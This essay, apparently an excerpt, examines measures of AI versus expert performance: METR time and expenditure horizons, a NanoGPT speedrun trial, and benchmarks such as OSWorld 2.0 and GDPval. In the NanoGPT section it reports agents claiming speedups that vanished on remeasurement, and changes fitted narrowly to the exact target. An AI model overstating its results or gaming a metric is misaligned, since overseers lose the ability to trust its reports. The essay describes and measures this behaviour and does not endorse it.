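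METR's past measurements don't settle the matter either. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves to them and found that the curves matched the past almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's estimates up to Opus 4.6 show no sign of the slowdown Hilton expected, but their error bars are too wide to show continuing acceleration. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts, since according to METR, changing how quickly doubling times shrink in the AI Futures Project's model can move its predicted date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

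AI may change the trend by automating AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected it to automate a substantial part of that research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time from there to a one-month horizon. METR's highest estimates are now close to tens of hours. This feedback could make growth superexponential even if Kokotajlo is wrong about skills.

AI's progress in mathematics made Hilton less sure of his position. In a 2026 post, he quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who had noticed that the problems AI could solve got about ten times longer each year, measured by how long they take a mathematician. AI went from school problems that take five seconds to olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes. Brown expected it to solve problems of about 15 hours the following year and thought it might solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems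 with a million-dollar prize each, in 2028. He says it happened much sooner.

Hilton says that strong evidence of such a break would count against his view, but that it would need careful checking. Famous successes are a biased sample because people hear about the problems AI solved but not about similar ones it failed to solve. AI may also have used much more computing power on the hardest problems. One commenter noted that the comparison mixes different success rates, more than 80% for olympiad problems but only about 20% for a Millennium Prize Problem.

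It's also uncertain how long the hardest problems take people. Mathematicians may spend thousands of hours on a problem without solving it, so the time needed could be much longer than anyone has recorded, or people may be unable to solve it at all. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, which isn't based on how long problems take people, shows no clear acceleration, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton replied that the index could rise steadily even if time horizons measured in human time were growing superexponentially, because the problems that take people longest aren't necessarily the hardest for AI.

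## Do experts regain the lead when both sides get more time and money?

METR's curves compare AI with people on tasks of different lengths. Other experiments keep the task fixed and vary how much time or money each side can spend on it. In several of these, AI was ahead on a small budget and people were ahead on a large one, so a claim about who is better at such a task needs to state the budget.

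The best-known early example of experts regaining the lead comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks released in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

Agents have since improved a lot on these tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27 for the model in Deep Think mode, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 1 means matching a human-written solution. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

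These scores don't show who would win at 32 hours, because the human solution isn't the same as the experts' 32-hour result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes splitting the earlier model's 32 hours on each task into 16 separate two-hour attempts and usually keeping the best score. This makes sense for an agent that stops making progress after two hours, but it relies on a scoring program that can pick the best attempt. Google DeepMind also left out two of the seven tasks because they needed internet access.

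*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal when agents and people tried to reproduce the results of machine learning papers from scratch. The people had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning. OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, but it mostly stopped improving after an hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. On three papers, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

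The conditions somewhat favoured the people, who could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Their score was also the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's was an average. The AI scores are now out of date. The best agent in the main test averaged 21% across all 20 papers in 2025, but a newer system described in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) scored 61% on one of them.

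### The expenditure horizon

Hours are an awkward way to set equal budgets, since an agent can use one chip or a thousand in the same hour. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing progress per dollar instead. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and people would make equal progress on a problem.

To find it, METR draws two curves on the same graph, with money spent on the horizontal axis and improvement on the vertical axis. The agent's curve typically rises quickly and then flattens. The human curve rises more slowly but keeps going, and METR treats it as a straight line over the range it studies. If people need c dollars for each 1% improvement and the agent achieves an improvement of A(x) percent after spending x dollars, the curves cross where

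A(x) = x/c

Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent quickly reaches 2% and then stops improving. The expenditure horizon is $5,000, because that is what people would need to reach 2%. The agent is far ahead on a budget of $1,000, but on a budget of $20,000 people would reach 8% and the agent would still be at 2%.

Unlike METR's time horizon, this measure takes into account the size of an improvement, not just whether it reaches a pass mark. It also counts the cost of experiments, which can be a large part of the cost of AI research.

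### The NanoGPT trial

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

To estimate what people's improvements cost, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to guess too low, the estimate was about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

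METR then ran agents based on six AI models, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 chips for experiments. All six reported faster training times.

Some of these gains disappeared when METR measured them again. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will often keep a lucky one. If 100 versions are all equally fast but each measurement has a random error of about 0.3%, the best of them will typically look about 0.75% faster than it is. METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no improvement, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

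Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. By METR's estimate of human costs, people could have achieved 4% for $10,000.

METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes he would accept. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he particularly liked a new way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own training logs. He rejected other changes, such as one that froze part of the model just before it reached the required standard, because they were too closely fitted to the exact target.

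The trial is some evidence that these agents were useful but couldn't replace the contestants. It is already somewhat dated because it didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why a second run adds less

Even if an agent can beat people on a budget of $1,000, running it ten times would not be a good way to spend $10,000. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person, but it can't reach the high ones. A second robot of the same height adds little, because the first has already picked most of the low apples.

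In their model, the share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The left-hand term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the right-hand term covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

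For example, suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds those 20 times as fast per dollar as people do. With r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 2 per $1,000, the share of apples picked would be:

| Amount spent | Agent alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 35% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 39% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The agent picks 35% of the apples with the first $1,000 and less than 5% with the next $1,000. The expenditure horizon is about $5,100, where each side has picked 40%.

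But the best way to spend $5,100 is to use the agent until another dollar spent on it would pick no more apples than a dollar spent on people, then spend the rest on people. In this example, the switch comes after about $1,270, and the total reaches 57%. The expenditure horizon is therefore a poor guide to when to stop using an agent. METR suggests another measure: how much money the agent saves by the time it makes sense to switch to people. Here people would have needed about $4,600 to pick what the agent picked for $1,270, so the saving is about $3,300.

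The model also predicts that an agent will look worse compared with people if other agents have already worked on the problem, because agents remove only low apples. People pick high and low apples at the same rate, so their earlier work leaves both the mix and the comparison unchanged. Earlier work by agents may have lowered METR's NanoGPT estimates, since AI had produced at least one of the records before the starting point.

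A different problem with starting from a much older record is that an agent may remember how people later improved it. METR found this had happened in some earlier runs and didn't use them as evidence.

Two examples from AI training fit this pattern. Cunningham and Shetty describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes, found about 20 that helped, and made training about 11% faster, but most of the changes were adjustments to existing settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people invented a new training algorithm called Muon, which cut training time by 21% and is now widely used elsewhere. Two improvements credited to AI cut it by only about 1% each.

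AI sometimes goes beyond small adjustments, though. Cunningham and Shetty also mention TTT-Discover, a system that made a piece of chip code run more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was similar to the best people's, but better executed.

Treating the agent's reach as fixed is also too simple. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a person's discovery can create new work for an agent, and that people can direct their search toward promising areas. In the NanoGPT trial, the newer models kept finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars. Each doubling of spending brought roughly equal gains, so returns per dollar fell steeply but without reaching a hard limit.

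### How much the crossing can move

METR's estimates depend heavily on the cost of human work. It recalculated the horizons of the two best models under different assumptions:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The largest figure is also more than METR spent on any run, so it presumably relies on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found little or nothing more with more spending.

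The size of the agent's improvement is much more stable than the expenditure horizon. When the human cost rises from $2,500 to $10,000, the improvement at Opus 4.8's crossing rises only from about 1.3% to 1.4%. So "Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 1.5% and then mostly got stuck" is probably a better summary of the trial than any single expenditure horizon.

The true human cost could easily be higher than $2,500, because METR didn't count the research papers that contestants borrowed ideas from or the time spent thinking and chatting about the speedrun in general. One contributor put that time at about 500 hours across 18 records, or about 28 hours per record. That is more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported spending directly on each of the six records.

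The hourly rate matters just as much, especially for a comparison with top experts. METR chose $150 an hour because it matches a starting salary for a junior AI researcher, but the people it interviewed were among the best in the world at this task. If their time were worth $600 an hour, a 1% improvement would cost $9,600, and the agents' horizons would be close to those in the bottom row of the table. The best experts may therefore be easier to beat per dollar, even if their work is harder to beat on quality.

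Other choices made the agents look worse. METR counted the cost of chips for the agents but not for people, although the two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted much of that money. It doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' curves were already fairly flat where they met the human line.

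The NanoGPT speedrun is also only one problem, and an unusually convenient one, because anyone can check an improvement in a few minutes and progress has come in small, regular steps. METR warns that the method works badly when progress depends on occasional breakthroughs. The method would be expensive to use for changes that only a huge training run can test.

METR didn't test people working with AI, so its results don't show how such teams would compare with people or AI alone. People who used AI only where it helped should do at least as well as either, but METR notes that AI assistance has sometimes made people perform worse.

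### When the curves stop crossing

An expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with an agent, exists only if the agent starts ahead and its returns then fall faster than people's. METR expects this to stop being true at some point. If an agent starts ahead and each extra dollar spent on it keeps buying at least as much progress as a dollar spent on people, people never catch up.

In the apple-picking model, the agent never falls behind people if it can reach every apple and finds them at least as fast per dollar as they do. An agent that costs almost nothing but can reach only 90% of the apples will eventually fall behind, although people might have to spend a great deal to overtake it.

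As with the crossing by task length, a very large or infinite crossing budget would be hard to measure, because no experiment has unlimited money. A curve that looks straight as far as $10,000 could flatten at $100,000. METR suggests that once the curves no longer cross, researchers should report what a 1% improvement costs with an agent, just as they do for people.

If more time and money no longer let experts regain the lead on any important problem in AI research, METR says, that would count as automated AI research under many definitions. It would also be stronger evidence that AI had overtaken experts than an AI win at any one budget.

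### Cost and time horizons

METR acknowledges that its time-horizon method doesn't fully specify how much agents may spend on tokens, experiments or anything else. A new model could therefore have a longer time horizon than older ones partly because it spends more on each task.

Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours, at $15 per attempt, and its successor completes half of those that take eight hours, at $600 per attempt. At $150 an hour, a person would charge $300 for the shorter task and $1,200 for the longer one. The newer model handles tasks four times as long with the same success rate, but the cost of an attempt has risen from 5% of the person's charge to 50%. Since half the attempts fail, each success on the longer task costs about $1,200, as much as the person charges, even if checking the results is free.

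One way to separate better models from bigger budgets is to count a success only if it costs less than a fixed fraction of what a person would charge. On the eight-hour task, the agent could spend $300 with a cap of one quarter, or $37.50 with a cap of one thirty-second. If horizons grew as quickly under a strict cap as without one, higher spending relative to people couldn't explain the growth. If they grew much more slowly, larger budgets would explain some of the apparent progress.

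METR thinks the budget matters less when an agent stops improving long before its spending reaches what a person would cost. In the NanoGPT trial, this was true of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which made little or no progress however much they spent. It was less true of the newer models, which were still finding improvements after spending as much as it would cost to pay people for a 1% improvement. Scores for agents like these are becoming harder to interpret when the budget isn't reported.

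## How far does the answer depend on which tasks are counted?

METR's expenditure horizons came from one problem, and the AtCoder results came from one kind of contest. A claim about "most tasks" has to combine results from thousands of kinds of work, so it has no definite meaning until someone decides how much weight each kind gets.

### Counting, hours and pay

Consider an invented example in which all work falls into 100 types of task. AI is a heavy favourite over the best experts on 70 of them, but those 70 types fill only 40% of working hours. The share of work on which AI is a heavy favourite is

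S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀₀f₁₀₀

Here fᵢ is 1 if AI is a heavy favourite on type i and 0 if it isn't, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. AI's abilities determine every f, but people have to choose the weights:

| How the tasks count | Share on which AI is a heavy favourite |
|---|---|
| Each type counts once | 70% |
| The same, after splitting each of the other 30 types into three | 44% |
| By working hours | 40% |
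| By pay, if the 70 types cost $100 an hour and the rest $40 | 63% |
| By pay, if the 70 types cost $40 an hour and the rest $100 | 21% |

Counting each type once is the hardest choice to defend, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the list. Splitting each of the other 30 types into three changes "most" to "less than half" without any change in what AI can do.

Hours and pay don't have this problem, but both change as people start using AI. If AI took over the 70 types completely, people would spend all their time on the other 30, and AI wouldn't be the favourite on any of the work people still did. Using hours or pay from a fixed year avoids this.

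Weights also matter in real benchmarks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark of long computer tasks, research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the tasks. When its developers matched the tasks to occupations and weighted them by total wages, preparing documents had the largest share (24%), followed by software and databases (18%).

The right weights depend on why someone is asking. An employer might weight tasks by pay, while someone worried about AI speeding up its own development would give nearly all the weight to AI research. Someone asking when AI could replace a whole profession needs to know about the tasks AI is worst at, since a job still needs a person if AI can do only nine-tenths of it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, makes a similar point about the whole economy. It adds that the two most common highly paid occupations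 in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks it studied mostly don't cover the key skills of either.

### How much horizons differ between kinds of work

In that publication, METR tested whether its time horizons hold outside its own tasks. It estimated how long people would need for the tasks in nine existing benchmarks. Many report only an overall score. For these, METR assumed that success falls with task length about as steeply as on its own tasks, then found the horizon that would produce the reported score. It warns that any single result from this method is noisy.

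| Kind of work | 50% horizon in early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, software, programming contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

METR described computer use as about two years behind the more intellectual kinds of work. This fits the other figures, since a horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling.

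Differences in growth rates matter more in the long run. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold. If these rates held, the gap between driving and software would become enormous, and the average across all tasks would be a poor guide to either.

AI is also far behind on physical tasks. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. AI could therefore fall short of a definition that includes every physical task, like the one Grace and colleagues used, long after it has overtaken experts at desk work.

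For some kinds of work, task length barely predicts whether AI will succeed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A longer video doesn't necessarily require more reasoning steps, because the question is usually just as short.

The price of a job can also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with the price a client paid. METR reports that price had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 could do a job, even though one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and be harder for AI. METR's researchers found this surprising and couldn't explain it. Nobody can safely assume, then, that AI will do cheap jobs before expensive ones.

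### Easy for people, hard for agents

The 2025 estimate for computer use is now out of date. It came mainly from the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people a median of about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 now completes 83.5% of a corrected version of those tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 much longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. One typical task is to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, collecting receipts from an email account, checking them against bank records and noticing when a new message changes the rules.

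In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best on these tasks, earning 54.8% of the available points but completing only 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and every model in that comparison failed all of the tasks longer than 163 minutes. So neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 had a 50% horizon of even 45 minutes on this kind of work, while METR estimated that the slightly older Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on software.

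The developers also compared how hard the tasks were for people and for agents. They called a task easy for people if it took them under half an hour, and hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the points on average.

| Time a skilled person needs | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

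The 44.4% is less reliable than it looks. The percentages fit a total of 108 tasks only if nine were easy for people. The 44.4% would then be the four of those nine that were hard for agents, with four more in between and one easy for agents too. The figure is also an average over five models, some of which seem to be much weaker than the best.

The explanation for the failures is more convincing than the percentages. In one task, a pop-up advertisement moves around a booking site. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent takes a screenshot and locates the close button, which has moved by the time the agent clicks. More reasoning about the screenshot doesn't help, and neither does programming skill.

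OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra, which came out after these tests, set a new standard in computer use. The best current agents would therefore probably score higher than those tested in June.

### Choices that flatter AI

Most benchmarks need tasks that a computer can grade, and AI companies can use any such task for reinforcement learning. METR says this makes it hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance, because the benchmark's tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones the companies train on.

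Automatic grading can also miss faults that a person would notice. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it was, because it had too few tests, bad formatting or other quality problems.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that checks whether AI can fix reported faults in open-source programs. People who maintain such programs reviewed AI's fixes for METR and would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests. METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on what the models can do, since better prompting or feedback from a reviewer might have led to acceptable code. But a score of 60% on the benchmark still doesn't show that AI can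 resolve 60% of real faults.

Clear goals also help AI. Contest organisers have to say exactly what counts as winning, while a manager may ask for a "better" website and discover what that means only after seeing a draft. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this kind of difference by rating METR's longer tasks for messiness. A task got one point for each of 16 features of real work it had, such as surroundings that change while the agent is working, mistakes that can't be undone, and information the agent has to find.

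METR's tasks averaged only about 3 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved about as quickly on messy tasks as on tidy ones. This suggests that messiness delays AI progress rather than preventing it, though METR's results don't show whether that holds for tasks scoring well above 8.

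### Choices that count against AI

A benchmark that every model passes is useless for comparing them, so developers tend to leave out whatever AI already does well. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in one or two years. First Proof dropped two candidate problems, which had a similar effect. Some visual puzzle benchmarks go further and use tasks chosen to be easy for people but hard for AI.

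Building a benchmark mostly from tasks AI can't do lowers its score and can also make its progress look too fast. Suppose AI can do 60 of the 100 tasks in some field. A developer builds a benchmark from the 40 tasks it can't do and 10 that it can, so AI starts with a score of 20%. A year later, it has learned to do half of the 40. Its benchmark score has tripled to 60%, but the share of the whole field it can do has risen only from 60% to 80%.

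METR suspects that benchmark developers may also prefer fields where they expect AI to improve soon after they publish. If so, published benchmarks will mostly show fast progress.

There is no reason to expect the choices that favor AI to cancel out the ones that count against it. METR says it doesn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is. It also doesn't know whether AI is behind by a constant factor on real tasks or is improving on them more slowly. A constant factor would only add a fixed delay before AI overtakes experts, while slower improvement could add a much longer one.

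### Software that is easy to check

Even within software, the choice of tasks can change the horizon from hours to months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt looks at programming work that is cheap and easy to check and doesn't need many new ideas, such as writing a faster replacement for an existing program. He estimates that AI's 50% horizon on such tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks and thinks a factor of more than 100 is plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four.

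Greenblatt thinks horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half as long as METR's. If METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is about right, his estimates imply horizons of four to six hours on those tasks and 240 hours, or six working weeks, on tasks that are easy to check.

His explanation is that an agent can write tests for its own work and keep improving the work until it passes. The agent will make some bad decisions, but the tests reveal many of them and it can try again. Without such tests, an agent with poor judgement often doesn't notice its mistakes. A second advantage of easily checked work is that AI companies can train models on it.

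Greenblatt tested AI agents on his own projects, after spending an hour or two writing guidance for them. On two large software projects, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code was poor and had bugs. On an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised, they made only as much progress as a few days to a little over a week of human work. They mostly tried small adjustments and were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue, much like the agents in METR's NanoGPT trial.

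He forecast that at the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. So even on these tasks, which suit AI best, he expected it to fall far short of 90% reliability on projects lasting months.

A commenter on the post questioned whether such tasks are really long. Suppose a company wants to rebuild an old program and has 1,000 tests that the new version must pass. If each test takes a programmer three hours, the project would take one person about a year and a half. But the company could hire 1,000 low-context workers, meaning skilled people who are new to the project. Each would pick a failing test, look at how the old program behaves, write the missing code and check that nothing else has broken. None would need to understand the whole program or work on it for more than an afternoon.

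The commenter therefore proposed a different measure for agents with large budgets: how long each member of a big team would need to stay on a project for the team to finish it. By this measure, AI's horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week instead of months or years. The commenter added that a team whose members stayed so briefly would make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and would write code that was hard to maintain. People find these same faults in large programs written by AI.

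Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days on this measure. He noted that he was assuming a budget of between 1% and 100% of what the human work would cost, not an unlimited one. He also argued that even a short horizon of this kind could matter, because an AI equivalent to a huge team whose members each stay for a week might speed up AI research a great deal.

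The reply weakens the inference from these tasks to others, but it doesn't show that AI is worse at these tasks than Greenblatt thought. If a thousand copies of an agent rebuild the program sooner and better than the best expert, AI has beaten the expert, even if no copy understood the whole program. But an agent that can rebuild a program by splitting a year and a half of work into three-hour pieces may still fail at a month-long research project that one person has to keep in their head.

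The boundary between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check may also move. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that whether a task looks impossible to verify may depend as much on what current models are good at as on the task itself. If so, more kinds of work could become easy to check, like Greenblatt's software projects, as models improve.

### Two benchmarks of paid work

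GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI's work with that of paid professionals, but they give opposite impressions of how good AI is. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from nine major industries, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval*, and the professionals who helped write them had an average of 14 years' experience. The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects worth an average of $600 each. Human judges compare each AI result with one by a paid professional, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and the main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

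The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5 (The Decoder gives 16.1%). The newer models also ran on better agent software, which may explain part of the rise. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 weren't out yet.

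The contrast is clearest between a single model's scores on the two tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals' work 70.9% of the time on GDPval. It scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better than GPT-5.2 on GDPval but scored only 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index.

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval requires documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets, which a model can produce by writing text and code. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, architecture, animation, video and audio. To do these well, an agent has to see or hear whether the result is right.

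The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* support this explanation. In two of them, agents produced work that a client would reject. When rebuilding a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, they made a model that looked reasonable but had the wrong dimensions. When editing a video, they worked from still frames and missed the timing of the transitions.

Task choice may not explain the whole difference between the two scores, because the benchmarks also use different professionals and different judges. A freelance project also has to be complete enough for a client to accept, so one bad file can make it fail. But someone could still get any score for GPT-5.2 between 2.5% and 70.9% by mixing the two kinds of task in different proportions.

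Neither benchmark has a recent score showing how often the best AI beats professionals on GDPval's tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is rated 1600, so Opus 5.5 should beat it about 82% of the time. But the leaderboard compares AI systems only with each other, so the ratings don't show whether Opus 5.5 is very likely to beat a professional.

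Scores on a third benchmark lie between the two. Agents' Last Exam has 122 public tasks from 55 parts of the economy, and agents can use code, files, web pages and ordinary desktop programs. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a top pass rate of 45.9%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%.

Even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI could do the jobs the tasks come from. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both improve, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already found out what the client wants and gathered the files, which can be a large part of a professional's work.

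### Does length matter in ordinary jobs?

The benchmark closest to a broad sample of jobs suggests task length matters much less than METR's results imply. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide" because AI improves gradually on tasks of every length. They contrast it with a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length.

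The March 2026 version of the study used over 17,000 evaluations by people with experience of the jobs, who rated AI answers from 1 to 9. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, meaning that a manager would find it minimally sufficient without edits. A score of 8 meant average and 9 meant superior quality. The study tested more than 40 models, including some old and small ones.

A tenfold increase in task length reduced the log-odds of success by only 0.31, enough to lower a success rate of 60%, the average, to about 52%. With the slope that METR treats as typical of its own tasks, the same increase would lower it to about 17%.

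In Mertens and colleagues' study, the relationship between task length and failure is so weak that METR's own rule would exclude it. When METR compared different kinds of work, it didn't calculate a horizon if doubling a task's length usually multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The typical figure is about 1.1 in the study, compared with about 1.8 on METR's tasks.

When the curve is this flat, a modest increase in the success rate produces a huge increase in the horizon. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to about 65%, while the 50% horizon rose from three or four hours to a week. The success rates give a better idea of what changed for someone with a three-hour task.

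The curve could be flat for reasons other than AI being good at long projects. The evaluators estimated how long the tasks take, and errors in these estimates would hide some of the effect of length. A long office task may also involve more routine writing rather than a longer chain of steps that all have to be right. And a person reading a report may accept mistakes that an automatic test would catch. Success collapsed on the longest tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which required agents to carry information through hundreds of steps and get the final result exactly right.

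In this study, success depended more on the quality required than on the length of the task. For a 90-minute task, the fitted curves imply that about 62% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 51% were at least average and 27% were superior. An answer counted as superior if it was better than an average worker's, a standard far below the best expert's.

The results also varied by occupation, and average success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair. In about a quarter of the job families, longer tasks clearly had lower success rates. Where the decline was steepest, a tenfold increase in length would reduce success from 60% to about 37%. In the other job families, the effect of length was too small to detect.

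The 73% figure for mechanics leaves out most repairs, because Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical work. They also used GPT-4 to select only tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a person's time. The figure therefore doesn't mean that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers.

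## How far does the answer depend on which experts are chosen?

Even on a fixed set of tasks, AI's lead depends on whose work it is compared with. METR's time horizons show this, because METR measures a task's length by how long particular people took to do it. If faster people had done the same tasks, every task would count as shorter, and so would every AI model's horizon.

### The people METR timed

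METR timed skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues think these professionals were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer.

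In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises how METR chose its experts. About 140 people made 563 attempts at tasks in the collection from which METR took most of its longer tasks. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that METR's figure for how long a typical task takes is based on only about three successful attempts. He argues that such a small and unusual sample can't show how long the tasks take humans in general. He is right, but a random sample of engineers would be even less useful for a comparison with top experts.

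Top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, so METR's task lengths are too long for a comparison with top engineers. Familiarity with a project would shorten them further. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

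Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose half of the people who try a task finish it in 4 hours, while the other half would need 16 hours but give up after 8. METR would record a length of 4 hours, but the geometric mean would have been 8 hours if everyone had finished. On many of METR's longer tasks, more than half of the attempts failed, so METR suspects that it has underestimated the lengths of some of these tasks and therefore AI's performance.

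This bias matters less when comparing AI with top experts. The people who finished a hard task were probably better at it than those who gave up, so their times are closer to a top expert's.

METR had to estimate the length of tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains why a contributor who wrote one of these tasks distrusts the estimates. METR's main evidence for the length of that task was the number of hours a tester reported, and both the contributor and the tester earned more if the number was higher. The contributor trusts this tester's honesty, but the arrangement could have inflated other estimates.

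### Why their own horizon was so short

The people METR tested had a 50% horizon (the task length at which they succeed half the time) of about an hour and a half. That looks surprisingly short, because METR paid them to work for up to eight hours per task.

METR distrusts this figure partly because some people lacked the expertise for their task and others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they got bored or were interrupted.

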